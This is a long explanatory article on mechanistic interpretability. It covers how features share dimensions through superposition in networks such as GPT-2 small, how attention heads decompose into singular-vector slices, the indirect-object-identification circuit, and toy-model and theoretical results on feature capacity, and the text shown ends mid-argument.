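# How neural network features share dimensions, and what this means for reading circuits

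## What are features, dimensions and attention heads?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to work out, step by step, how a trained neural network computes its outputs. At each stage of processing, the network holds a list of numbers called an *activation vector*, and the length of that list is its number of *dimensions*. It is hard to tell what each part of the vector represents, partly because networks seem to represent many more properties of their input than they have dimensions, using directions that overlap. This is called *superposition*, and it also makes it harder to tell what each part of the network does.

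Much of the detailed work is on GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by current standards, but researchers have studied its internals more thoroughly than those of almost any other model, and they still use it to test new methods.

### Features as directions

An activation vector in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers, so it is a point in a 768-dimensional space. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents ("this word is a name", say), and the usual working assumption is that each feature has its own direction in that space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the activation vector as a sum:

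$$a = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. A later part of the network can read a feature by taking the dot product of $a$ with the right direction. The feature may be a complicated function of the text, because only the last step, from features to vector, has to be linear.

The definition of a feature is less settled than this suggests. The same paper considers three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. The first includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second excludes properties a model has learned but people have not discovered. The paper leans towards the third, though it describes this definition as slightly circular. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular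 Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, instead require a feature to be a vector with a consistent meaning and some functional role in the model. They cite considerable evidence that many concepts occupy a single direction or a small subspace (a flat region spanned by a few directions), but they say that finding the right decomposition of an arbitrary activation is an unsolved problem.

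### Polysemantic neurons are not the same thing as superposition

A *neuron* is one coordinate of an activation vector in a layer where the architecture makes the coordinates special, usually by applying an activation function to each one separately. Such a layer has a *privileged basis*. Neurons often do not represent single features. Many are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

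Superposition is one explanation of polysemanticity, and people often confuse the two. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, one along the direction (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the two directions are at right angles, so a dot product with either one recovers its feature exactly. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees lines up each feature with its own axis, which removes the polysemanticity. If the layer also has a third feature, the three directions cannot all be at right angles in a plane, so a reading of one feature will pick up something from the others. This error is called *interference*, and no rotation removes all of it.

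The post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes a small network with four neurons that learns to multiply two numbers, $x$ and $y$. One natural method uses the identity $4xy = (x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2$, with neurons that approximate the two squares. Anyone who varied $x$ and $y$ one at a time would find neurons that respond to both and might suspect superposition, even though the problem has exactly two dimensions and the network has enough neurons to represent both. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) also lists rotated orthogonal features as a separate cause of polysemantic neurons, along with redundancy from noise during training.

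A method that finds the right rotation completely solves the first problem but doesn't help with the second. The post includes a guess that superposition causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity in real models, but no demonstration either way.

### The residual stream

A transformer language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. The vector begins as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Each layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. A layer contains *attention heads*, which move information between positions, and an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that works on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the *residual stream* and treats it as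 a communication channel, in which heads and MLPs write by adding their output and later ones read by multiplying the stream by their weights.

The stream has no privileged basis. Rotating the whole 768-dimensional space, and every weight matrix to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no reason to look for meaning in an individual coordinate such as number 300. Whatever a component adds stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it.

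Space in the residual stream is therefore scarce. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and each head's output has 64 dimensions. Together, the heads produce 9,216 dimensions of output, but the stream has only 768, and the MLPs write to it too. Any two heads could easily write to separate dimensions, but there isn't enough room for all 144 to do so.

### One attention head

A head has four weight matrices. For the token doing the attending, the *query token*, the head multiplies its stream vector $x$ by the query weights $W_Q$ to get 64 numbers. For each token it might attend to, a *key token* with stream vector $y$, it multiplies by the key weights $W_K$ and gets another 64. The dot product of the two lists is the *attention score*:

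$$s(x,y) = (W_Q x)^\top (W_K y) = x^\top \Omega\, y, \qquad \Omega = W_Q^\top W_K$$

The product $\Omega$ is the head's *QK matrix*. In GPT-2, a query token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The head divides the scores by 8 (the square root of 64) and passes them through *softmax*, a function that exponentiates each number and then scales the results to add up to one. The resulting numbers are the *attention weights*. With only two candidate tokens, scores of 20 and 12 would give weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change them.

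The head then multiplies each key token's stream vector by the value weights $W_V$, averages the results using the attention weights, and multiplies that average by the output weights $W_O$ to get back to 768 dimensions. The product $W_O W_V$ is the *OV matrix*. The QK matrix determines where a head attends and the OV matrix determines what it copies from there, and one can study the two separately.

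These formulas leave out the constant offsets in GPT-2's queries and keys, which *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) absorbs by appending a 1 to every stream vector. They also leave out a normalisation step that rescales the stream before each head reads it.

### Rank, and the singular value decomposition

The QK matrix of a head in GPT-2 small is 768 by 768, but everything it computes passes through only 64 numbers. Its *rank*, the number of independent input directions that affect its output, is therefore at most 64. For each token, the attention score depends on at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions on the query side and at most 64 on the key side, which may be different ones. The remaining dimensions, at least 704 on each side, don't affect the score and make up that side's *null space*.

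The *singular value decomposition* (SVD) shows which directions those are. It rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$\Omega = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Franco and Crovella call each piece a *slice*. For a QK matrix, a slice consists of a query direction $u$, a key direction $v$ and a strength $\sigma$. All the query directions are at right angles to one another, and so are all the key directions. Here is a 2 by 2 case:

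$$\begin{pmatrix}6&4\\8&-3\end{pmatrix} = 10\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + 5\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\-0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the query token's vector is (1, 2) and the key token's is (1, 1). The query vector extends 2.2 along the first slice's query direction, (0.6, 0.8), and the key vector extends 1 along its key direction, (1, 0). The slice has strength 10, so it contributes 10 × 2.2 × 1 = 22. The second slice likewise contributes 5 × (−0.4) × 1 = −2. The attention score is the sum, 20, and nearly all of it comes from the first slice.

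If the second strength were zero, the matrix would have rank one. A key token with vector (0, 1) would score zero against every query token, because its vector would lie in the matrix's null space.

An attention head in GPT-2 small has up to 64 slices. The weights fix the slices, but how much each one contributes depends on the two tokens. A slice doesn't necessarily correspond to a feature, because the SVD splits even a matrix of random numbers into slices.

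### Circuits and the tools for finding them

A *circuit* is the set of components, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) defines it as a subgraph of the model's computation, with attention heads as the main nodes. Other researchers have described finer-grained circuits, with features as the nodes.

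Researchers test whether a component belongs to a circuit by interfering with it. *Ablation* removes a component or a direction and measures what changes. The crude version, zero ablation, sets the component's output to zero, which can mislead because later layers may rely on its average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, so they replaced each output with its mean over a set of similar sentences. *Patching* swaps in the component's value from a different input. If the model's output changes accordingly, the component carried some of the information that differs between the two inputs. Path patching restricts the swap to chosen routes out of the component, and subspace patching swaps only the part of an activation along certain directions.

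Franco and Crovella point out that patching is slow, usually needs a purpose-built set of contrasting inputs, and can miss alternative routes or cause other parts of the model to compensate.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small, separate network used to find a model's features. It is trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, in the hope that these directions are the model's features. Franco and colleagues object that sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train, and suggest that some of their known faults may come from fitting the model's activations without using its weights.

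### Indirect object identification

The standard test case for circuit methods is *indirect object identification* (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 such sentences and found that it assigned the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the task to study where the model goes wrong, reports an accuracy of 79.7%, presumably under stricter scoring than a comparison of the two names.

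Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes. Five of those classes do the main work, roughly in this order:

- **Previous-token heads** copy information about each token to the position after it. In the example, "went" receives a trace of the first "John".
- **Duplicate-token heads** act at the second "John". They attend to the first one and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
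- **Induction heads** produce much the same signal by a different route. From the second "John" they attend to "went", because of the trace that the previous-token heads left there.
- **S-inhibition heads** (S for subject) act at the last word, "to". They attend to the second "John" and write into the stream a signal that reduces the next group's attention to both occurrences of that name.
- **Name mover heads** also act at "to". With "John" suppressed, they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

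The evidence is strongest for the last two groups. Wang and colleagues applied the OV matrix of each of the three name movers to names in general and found the same name among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they patched the four S-inhibition heads, the name movers' attention shifted back towards the first "John". The S-inhibition signal had two parts, one for the identity of the repeated name and one for its position, and position mattered more. For the duplicate-token and induction heads, Wang and colleagues list several checks that they did not have time to run.

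The other two classes show how ablation can mislead. Negative name movers push the output away from the correct name, possibly as a hedge. Backup name movers do little copying until the regular name movers are removed, and then they do much more. Removing all three regular ones reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 5%. An ablation that changes almost nothing is therefore poor evidence that the removed part was inactive. A circuit can also work well by itself without fully matching the model's behavior. This one recovers 87% of the full model's preference for the right name, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

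Wang and colleagues treated each head as a unit, but later work has looked inside heads. Franco and Crovella found that a head's score for a given pair of tokens in this task typically comes from 20 slices or fewer, often just two or three, while the contributions of the rest roughly cancel. *Beyond Components* (2025) likewise found that most heads act strongly along only a few singular directions. A researcher might keep those few as the head's *signal dimensions*, discard the others as *noise dimensions*, and draw the circuit from what remains.

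It is unclear whether the noise dimensions are inert. Their contributions cancel when summed in one score, but the individual terms may still be large, or may matter for a different pair of tokens. It is also unclear what a subspace can show about a circuit. If changing the activations along a few directions changes the model's answer, that may not mean the model was using those directions to reach it.

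## How can a layer hold more features than it has dimensions?

Superposition lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions, but the features interfere with one another. Elhage and colleagues studied this tradeoff in a network so small that one can plot every feature direction.

### The toy model

The network takes a list $f$ of $n$ feature values, compresses it into a vector $h$ of only $m$ numbers, and tries to reconstruct the list:

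$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $w_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, and multiplying $h$ by $W^\top$ takes the dot product of $h with each direction. The *bias* $b$ adds a constant to each result, and ReLU then sets negative results to zero.

The features are synthetic, so the experimenters know exactly what the network ought to store. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, its *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Real features seem to be sparse too: most words in a text have nothing to do with Martin Luther King. Each feature also has an *importance* $I_i$, which determines how much an error in it counts. Training minimises the average of

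$$\sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat f_i)^2$$

Without the ReLU, the network can do no better than keep the $m$ most important features and drop the rest, however sparse they are. With the ReLU, it does the same if every feature is always active, but it can store more features when they are sparse. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five features and two dimensions. With no sparsity, the two most important features each got a dimension and the other three were dropped. At 80% sparsity, the network stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and dropped the least important one. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. In a larger network with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features overlapped first as sparsity increased, and the most important ones last.

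The loss explains why. For the network without a ReLU, it behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j)^2$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. In this version, the benefit of representing an extra feature never outweighs the interference it causes. Adding a ReLU removes some of the interference. Suppose only one feature is active, and its direction has a negative dot product with another feature's direction. The other feature's reading is then negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero, which is correct because that feature is inactive. A slightly negative bias can also make a small positive overlap harmless, although it shrinks the true readings too. Inputs with several active features still produce errors, but such inputs are rare when features are sparse.

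The switch from one arrangement to another is sudden. Elhage and colleagues gave a network two features and one dimension, and varied the sparsity of both features and the importance of the second. Depending on these settings, the network dropped the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored both in the same dimension, with sharp borders between the three regions. They also calculated the loss of each arrangement directly. The best arrangement changes abruptly where the loss curves cross, which physicists would call a first-order phase change. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath reports one more region, at low sparsity, where the network stores a blend of the two features.

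### Two features in one dimension

If the first feature has direction +1 and the second has direction −1, with no bias, then $h = f_1 - f_2$, and the two readings are $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$.

If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, then $h$ is 0.8 and the readings are (0.8, 0), which is correct. If the first is active at 0.8 and the second at 0.5, then $h$ is 0.3 and the readings are (0.3, 0). The first reading is much too low, and the second feature is missed entirely. No other way of reading $h$ would fix this, because the first feature alone at 0.3 gives the same $h$.

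Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, work out how well this code does on average when each feature is either 0 or 1. Let each be 1 with probability $p$, independently of the other. The ReLU reading goes wrong only when both are on, which happens with probability $p^2$. The share of a feature's variance that the reading explains is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

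This is about 95% when $p$ is 0.05 and about 99% when $p$ is 0.01, and it approaches 100% as the features get sparser. The best linear decoder explains exactly 50% at any sparsity. Half of the variation in $h$ comes from the other feature, and a linear decoder can't clip it away because it can only rescale and shift $h$.

An alternative is to give the first feature the whole dimension and always read the second as zero. That scheme has an expected squared error of $p$, compared with $2p^2$ for the overlapping code, so overlap has a lower error when the features are sparse enough that $p$ is below one half. If we instead guess the dropped feature's average value, overlap has a lower error only when $p$ is below one third.

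Researchers often train a *linear probe*, a linear decoder for one property, to test whether a model represents that property. In the example above, a probe would explain at most half the variance, although a single ReLU recovers the feature almost perfectly. A mediocre probe score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

### Interference, overlap and capacity

In the toy model, the network reads each feature along the direction in which it wrote it. In general the two directions can differ. If $v_i$ is the direction used to read feature $i$, the reading is

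$$v_i\cdot h = (v_i\cdot w_i)\,f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (v_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j$$

The first term is the signal. The sum is the interference: each other active feature adds its own strength times the dot product of its writing direction with $v_i$. (The same overlaps can create apparent connections between features in a model's weights, known as interference weights.)

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, stress that only the dot products between reading and writing directions matter. Suppose a network writes "happy" along (1, 0) and "cat" along (0.6, 0.8). These directions overlap a lot, but a later layer that reads "happy" along (1, −0.75) and "cat" along (0, 1.25) recovers both features with no interference. Two feature directions that overlap in the residual stream may therefore not interfere for a particular attention head, depending on which directions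 the head's weights read.

This trick removes interference completely only while there are no more features than dimensions. Beyond that point some overlap is unavoidable, and there is a lower bound on how much. If $n$ directions of length one share $m$ dimensions, with $n$ larger than $m$, then

$$\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{n(n-m)}{m}$$

The bound follows from the table of all dot products. Its diagonal has $n$ ones, so its eigenvalues add up to $n$. At most $m$ eigenvalues are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least $n^2/m$. The squared entries of the table have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues, so subtracting the $n$ diagonal entries leaves at least $n^2/m - n$. Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane meet the bound exactly, because each of the six ordered pairs has a dot product of −1/2 and the squares add up to 1.5.

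It follows that at least one pair must overlap by $\sqrt{(n-m)/(m(n-1))}$ or more, which is called the Welch bound. The bound can be small when there are many dimensions. For 10,000 features in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream, it is about 0.035. If every pair overlapped by this much, one other active feature would change a reading by only 3 or 4 percent of that other feature's strength. If twenty others were active at full strength and all changed the reading in the same direction, the error would be 0.69 and the reading would be useless. If the signs of their effects were random, they would mostly cancel and leave an error of around 0.16.

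One can also ask how much of a dimension each feature gets. Elhage and colleagues define a quantity they call feature dimensionality, and Shi and colleagues show that it equals what other researchers call *feature capacity*:

$$C_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2}$$

The sum includes $j = i$. A feature at right angles to all the others has capacity 1, and the capacities of all features together can't exceed $m$. Each member of an opposite pair has capacity 1/2, each corner of a triangle 2/3, and each corner of a pentagon 2/5. Capacity is purely geometric, so it doesn't measure how accurately a decoder can recover the feature or whether the network uses it.

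### The shapes that training finds

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions. The features' capacities clustered at a few fractions, which matched those of features arranged in opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons, tetrahedra (3/4) and square antiprisms (3/8). The network had split its features into small groups at right angles to one another, so each feature interfered only with others in its group.

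Triangles work for the same reason as opposite pairs. If one feature of a triangle is active at strength $t$, the raw readings are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, and the ReLU removes the two errors. But if all three are equally active, their directions add up to zero, and $h$ is the same as if nothing were active. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions have a positive dot product of about 0.31. The ReLU alone doesn't remove the resulting errors, so the network also learns a negative bias.

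Elhage and colleagues suspected that these neat shapes were at least partly specific to their toy model, and later results support this. Shi and colleagues report that a toy model with a quadratic loss tends to put its features into one large overlapping block, and that correlated features can form clusters and circles.

Correlation probably matters a lot in language, where features rarely occur independently. In the toy model, features that never occur together tended to end up in opposite directions, where they could cause little interference. Features that always occur together got separate dimensions if there was room and lay side by side if there wasn't. Similar directions can be useful when each feature is evidence for the other. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", but notes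 that sharing similar directions makes "Christmas in July" harder to represent.

In one of these experiments, Elhage and colleagues gave a network ten dimensions and two sets of ten features, where the features in a set always occurred together. The network gave the features within each set nearly orthogonal directions, and the overlap was between the two sets. As a result, there was almost no superposition on inputs that used only one set. Nobody has shown that language models do something similar, but if they do, a study that uses only one kind of sentence, as studies of the IOI task do, might find nearly orthogonal features in a layer that has heavy superposition on ordinary text.

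### How wide does the layer have to be?

The answer depends on how one reads the features out. Mathematicians had already studied a version of this question under the name *compressed sensing*. Suppose at most $k$ of $n$ features are active at once. If the directions are suitable (random ones usually are), about $k\log(n/k)$ dimensions are enough to recover all the features exactly. To do this, the decoder must solve an optimisation problem. Among all lists of feature values that would produce the observed $h$, it finds the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum, which favours lists with few nonzero entries.

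A layer of a neural network can't do that in one step. Its first operation on its input is to multiply it by a matrix, so it can pick out a feature directly only if a dot product is enough. An attention head is in the same position, since its query and key weights are matrices too. Garg and colleagues therefore asked how many dimensions a linear decoder needs if every reading must be within a fixed error of the truth, for every possible combination of $k$ active features. They proved that about $k^2\log n$ dimensions are enough, and that one can't do much better:

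$$\text{at least of order}\quad \frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{n}{k}$$

The first result comes from choosing directions at random. With that many dimensions, every dot product between two directions is below $\varepsilon/k$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error. Even if $k$ active features all shift a reading the same way, the total error stays below $\varepsilon$. The second result holds for any choice of directions. If the layer is too narrow, some feature has at least $2k$ others that each shift its reading by more than $\varepsilon/k$. At least $k$ of those shift it the same way, so the total error exceeds $\varepsilon$ on an input where exactly those $k$ are active.

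With either sparse optimisation or linear reading, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But doubling $k$, the number of features active together, roughly doubles the width needed for sparse optimisation and roughly quadruples the width needed for linear reading.

Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and an activation function to the linear decoder barely helps. A ReLU helped much more in the two-feature example because that example measures average error over sparse inputs, so the code can do well even though it fails when both features are on. The theorem doesn't allow failure on any combination of features.

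Vompa relaxes this standard by fixing a set of $k$ active features first and then drawing the directions at random. The interference terms mostly cancel, as in the example with twenty features above, and about $k\log n$ dimensions are enough with high probability. The same directions may still fail for some other set of $k$ features.

| How the features are read | What is guaranteed | Width needed, roughly |
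|---|---|---|
| Linear decoder | Small error on every combination of $k$ active features | $k^2\log n$ |
| Linear decoder, random directions | Small error on one given combination, with high probability | $k\log n$ |
| Sparse optimisation | Exact recovery of every combination | $k\log(n/k)$ |

The gap is large in practice. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each either 0 or 1, with 20 active at a time. If we allow an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance that the random directions turn out badly, the construction in Garg and colleagues' proof needs about 74,000 dimensions. That is useless, because 10,000 dimensions would give every feature its own. Vompa's formula gives about 2,300 for the same case.

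Even that is three times the width of GPT-2 small, though Vompa notes that the bound is conservative. With GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, random directions and the same 20 active features, a reading would typically be off by 0.16. An error above 0.5 is very unlikely for any one feature, but with almost 10,000 inactive features, about ten would appear active by chance. A real model can do better than random directions by making the directions of features that often occur together closer to orthogonal.

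Vompa cites a proof that transformers can also decode features over several layers, instead of in one linear step, with the kind of iterative method used for sparse optimisation. A model that did this could pack features too densely for any linear probe or standard sparse autoencoder to separate. The proof doesn't establish whether trained transformers do this.

### Storing features is cheaper than computing them

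The network described so far only has to reproduce its input. A real layer also computes new features from old ones, which takes many more neurons.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) consider a network that receives yes-or-no features and has to output the AND of certain pairs, such as "this word is a name" and "this word has occurred before". Both the inputs and the outputs are in superposition. If there are $q$ outputs and only a few are on at once, about $\log q$ dimensions are enough to store them, but computing them takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{q\log q}$ neurons. They also construct a network that comes close to this limit. Ignoring constant factors, a million outputs take about twenty dimensions to store and a few thousand neurons to compute.

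The lower bound comes from counting the bits needed to specify which pair of inputs goes with which output. There are $q!$ ways to order $q$ outputs, so specifying one takes about $q\log q$ bits. A layer with $N$ neurons has about $N^2$ weights, and if each weight carries a fixed number of bits, $N^2$ has to be at least of order $q\log q$. This means that $N$ neurons can compute at most about $N^2/\log N$ features. The bound doesn't apply to storage, because the directions can be random and the weights don't have to encode how the features relate to one another. The number of features that $N$ neurons can store grows exponentially with $N$.

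Shi and colleagues note that this limit applies to a network design that must be able to handle any list of pairs, given the right weights. A network for one particular list can be smaller. They describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues that computes the AND of every pair of features at once. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it turns on only when at least two of its inputs are on. To read the AND of two features, one averages all the neurons that receive both. Other active features sometimes turn on the same neurons, but if the inputs are sparse, the average stays close to the right answer. When the inputs are themselves in superposition, the width grows roughly as the square root of the number of input features, which is about the fourth root of the number of pairs.

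Hänni and colleagues also showed that a suitable random layer allows this kind of reading, so a probe can decode the AND of two features from an untrained network. Finding such a feature with a probe therefore does not show that the model learned to compute it, or that any later layer uses it.

### Do trained toy networks compute in superposition?

These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. In one early example, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute values of its input features. It learned to share neurons among several features, with some neurons cancelling the interference that others caused. *Compressed Computation* (2025) objects that the computation in early toy models was largely trivial, and that their hidden layers were narrower than their inputs, which makes it hard to tell computation in superposition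 from other ways of computing many functions with few neurons.

A sharper dispute concerns a network that Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to Shi and colleagues, the network had 50 neurons and had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than if it had computed 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest. Braun and colleagues took this as evidence that the network computed more functions than it had neurons.

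Bhagat and colleagues then found a flaw in the setup. A connection carried the network's input straight to the output through a fixed random embedding, which made the task mathematically the same as computing the ReLUs plus a linear mixture of all the features. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared, even if they started from a network that had already learned the original task. They concluded that the network probably did not compute in superposition, although they could not fully explain its low loss.

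*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) revisits the task without the mixture and trains on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. With squared error, the network still computes half the features and drops the other half. The fourth power penalises a large error on one feature much more than small errors on many, and the network spreads its errors evenly over all 100. Each feature then uses five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron serves ten to twelve features.

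An intervention supports this account. When the experimenters moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, the output switched to the other feature in every pair they tested. The outputs were only about 81% as strong as they should have been, so the computation is approximate.

The two later papers are compatible. A modified version of the original network is good evidence for computation in superposition, although the original was not. But this result depends on an unusual loss function, and language models train on a loss that differs from those of both networks, so it is hard to say whether they would behave like the original network or the modified one.

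### Evidence from language models

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so we can't count them and compare the total with the number of dimensions. The best-known estimates come from sparse autoencoders. Adler and Shavit cite 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet that found about twelve million interpretable features. The researchers who did that work thought the real number was probably orders of magnitude higher. If even a small fraction of those twelve million are real, the model has far more features than dimensions.

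A sparse autoencoder produces a large set of directions because its designers build it to, and it can split one feature into many. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 experiment in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A long list of directions with plausible labels is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

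Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to get a more careful count. They take the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds and calculate each one's share $p_i$ of the total activation over many inputs. The number of *effective features* is then

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

If all directions are equally active, $F$ is the number of directions, and rarely active directions count for less. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means that features must share dimensions. On toy models, where the true value is known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with that value.

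They then applied it to Pythia-70M, a small open language model. In the second MLP, about 21,000 autoencoder directions were active at least some of the time. The paper gives the effective number of features as 5,600 in one place and as 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons, in another. Either figure would mean a lot of superposition. The effective number was highest in the MLPs and lowest in the attention layers.

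In small transformers that reversed or sorted short sequences, the measure never rose above 1, which indicates no superposition. When Bereska and colleagues forced these networks into fewer dimensions, the networks stopped working and the measure still did not rise above 1. This fits the toy model, since features in these tasks are probably active on nearly every input rather than sparse. But the absolute numbers depend on the autoencoder. With a weak sparsity penalty, the count kept rising as the autoencoder got larger. Bereska and colleagues call their findings preliminary and recommend comparing networks measured in the same way rather than relying on any single count.

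Further evidence comes from how language models improve with size. Random directions in $m$ dimensions have an average squared overlap of $1/m$. Shi and colleagues describe work by Liu and colleagues (2025), who argue that if interference is the main source of error, the loss should fall in proportion to $1/m$ as a model gets wider. Liu and colleagues fitted a power law to open language models and found an exponent of $0.91 \pm 0.04$, close to the predicted 1. Other mechanisms could produce a similar curve, and nobody has yet tested whether changing the interference changes the loss as the theory predicts.

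Liu and colleagues also measured overlap directly in the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for each token, treating every token as a feature. Overlap is certain there because GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens and only 768 dimensions. They did not measure the intermediate layers, where attention heads read and write. Some of what those layers represent may not fit the idea of one direction per feature. Shi and colleagues cite studies finding that language models represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions.

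## How do features share the dimensions of one attention head?

An attention head in GPT-2 small computes all its attention scores through at most 64 slices. If the query and key directions of these slices matched features, we could find out what a head responds to by looking at its weights. Franco and colleagues cite several studies, on language models and on vision models, in which they seemed to match. It isn't obvious why they should, because the SVD forces the query directions to be at right angles to one another, while features in superposition overlap. To find out when the match occurs, Franco and colleagues built a toy model in which they could observe both the features and the slices.

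### A toy model with an attention head

The model starts from the autoencoder that Elhage and colleagues used, but treats the compressed vector $Wf$ as a token and adds an attention head. The head compares a query token $x = Wf$ with several key tokens $y = Wg$, where $g$ lists the feature strengths in that key token. It computes a score $x^\top\Omega\,y$ for each key token and applies softmax to the scores.

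The experimenters decide what the head should attend to by setting a target score for each pair of tokens:

$$t(x,y) = \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, f_i\, g_j$$

$T_{ij}$ is the amount that feature $i$ in the query token and feature $j$ in the key token together add to the target score when both are fully present. Suppose $T_{12}$ is 24 and every other entry is zero. If the query token contains feature 1 at strength 0.5 and the key token contains feature 2 at strength 0.8, the target score is 24 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 9.6. If either feature is missing, the target score is zero.

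Softmax turns the target scores into target attention weights $p_k$, one for each key token, and the head's own scores into weights $q_k$. Training minimises

$$L = \lVert f-\hat f\rVert^2 \;-\; \lambda\sum_k p_k\log q_k$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the *attention loss*, a cross-entropy that is lowest when the head's attention weights equal the target weights. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Training adjusts the feature directions and the head's weights together, so each can adapt to the other.

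### Each pair gets its own slice

The first experiment had 20 features in ten dimensions. Without the head, the features formed ten opposite pairs, one per dimension. Franco and colleagues then added a head with one pair of interest, meaning that it should attend when one given feature is in the query token and another is in the key token. After training, only one slice had a large strength. Its query direction aligned with the first feature and its key direction with the second.

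The two features also moved to right angles with the other 18, which then shared the remaining eight dimensions. The feature capacity of each of the two rose from half a dimension to a whole one, while the average for the others fell from a half to at most 4/9. A head can therefore change how the whole layer stores its features, and the features it uses may overlap much less than the layer's average suggests.

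The same thing happened with more pairs, in a model with 100 features, 50 dimensions and 20 pairs of interest. Each pair got its own slice, and pairs with higher target scores got stronger slices. The 40 features of interest again moved away from the rest. If each of them were exactly at right angles to every other feature, the remaining 60 features would have only ten dimensions to share.

In a smaller run with four pairs, the first slice's query direction aligned with its feature by about step 1,500, while the feature hardly moved. The second slice's query direction shifted until about step 4,000, and then its feature abruptly moved into alignment with it.

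Alignment held across different random seeds, context lengths and numbers of features. It could also occur with rotary position encoding, which many newer models use to rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. But the toy features were not very sparse. By default, each was present with probability 0.52, so a token contained about ten of the 20. In one series of runs, alignment was essentially perfect down to a probability of 0.074. At 0.038, four of the eight features of interest no longer matched their expected slices, and at 0.02, six didn't.

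Franco and colleagues explain that pairs this rare don't occur often enough for the model to learn them. Many features of language are even rarer, but a language model also trains on far more tokens, so even rare pairs may occur often enough. The toy experiments don't show whether they do.

### Why the directions line up

The pair of interest is $a_1$ (in the query token) and $b_1$ (in the key token). Their score $a_1^\top\Omega\,b_1$ has to be large, so $\Omega b_1$ should point towards $a_1$. Other query features should score low with $b_1$, so $\Omega b_1$ should not point towards them. By the same argument, $\Omega^\top a_1$ should point towards $b_1$. If $\Omega$ maps $b_1$ to a multiple of $a_1$, and $\Omega^\top$ maps $a_1$ to a multiple of $b_1$, then $a_1$ and $b_1$ are by definition the query and key directions of a slice.

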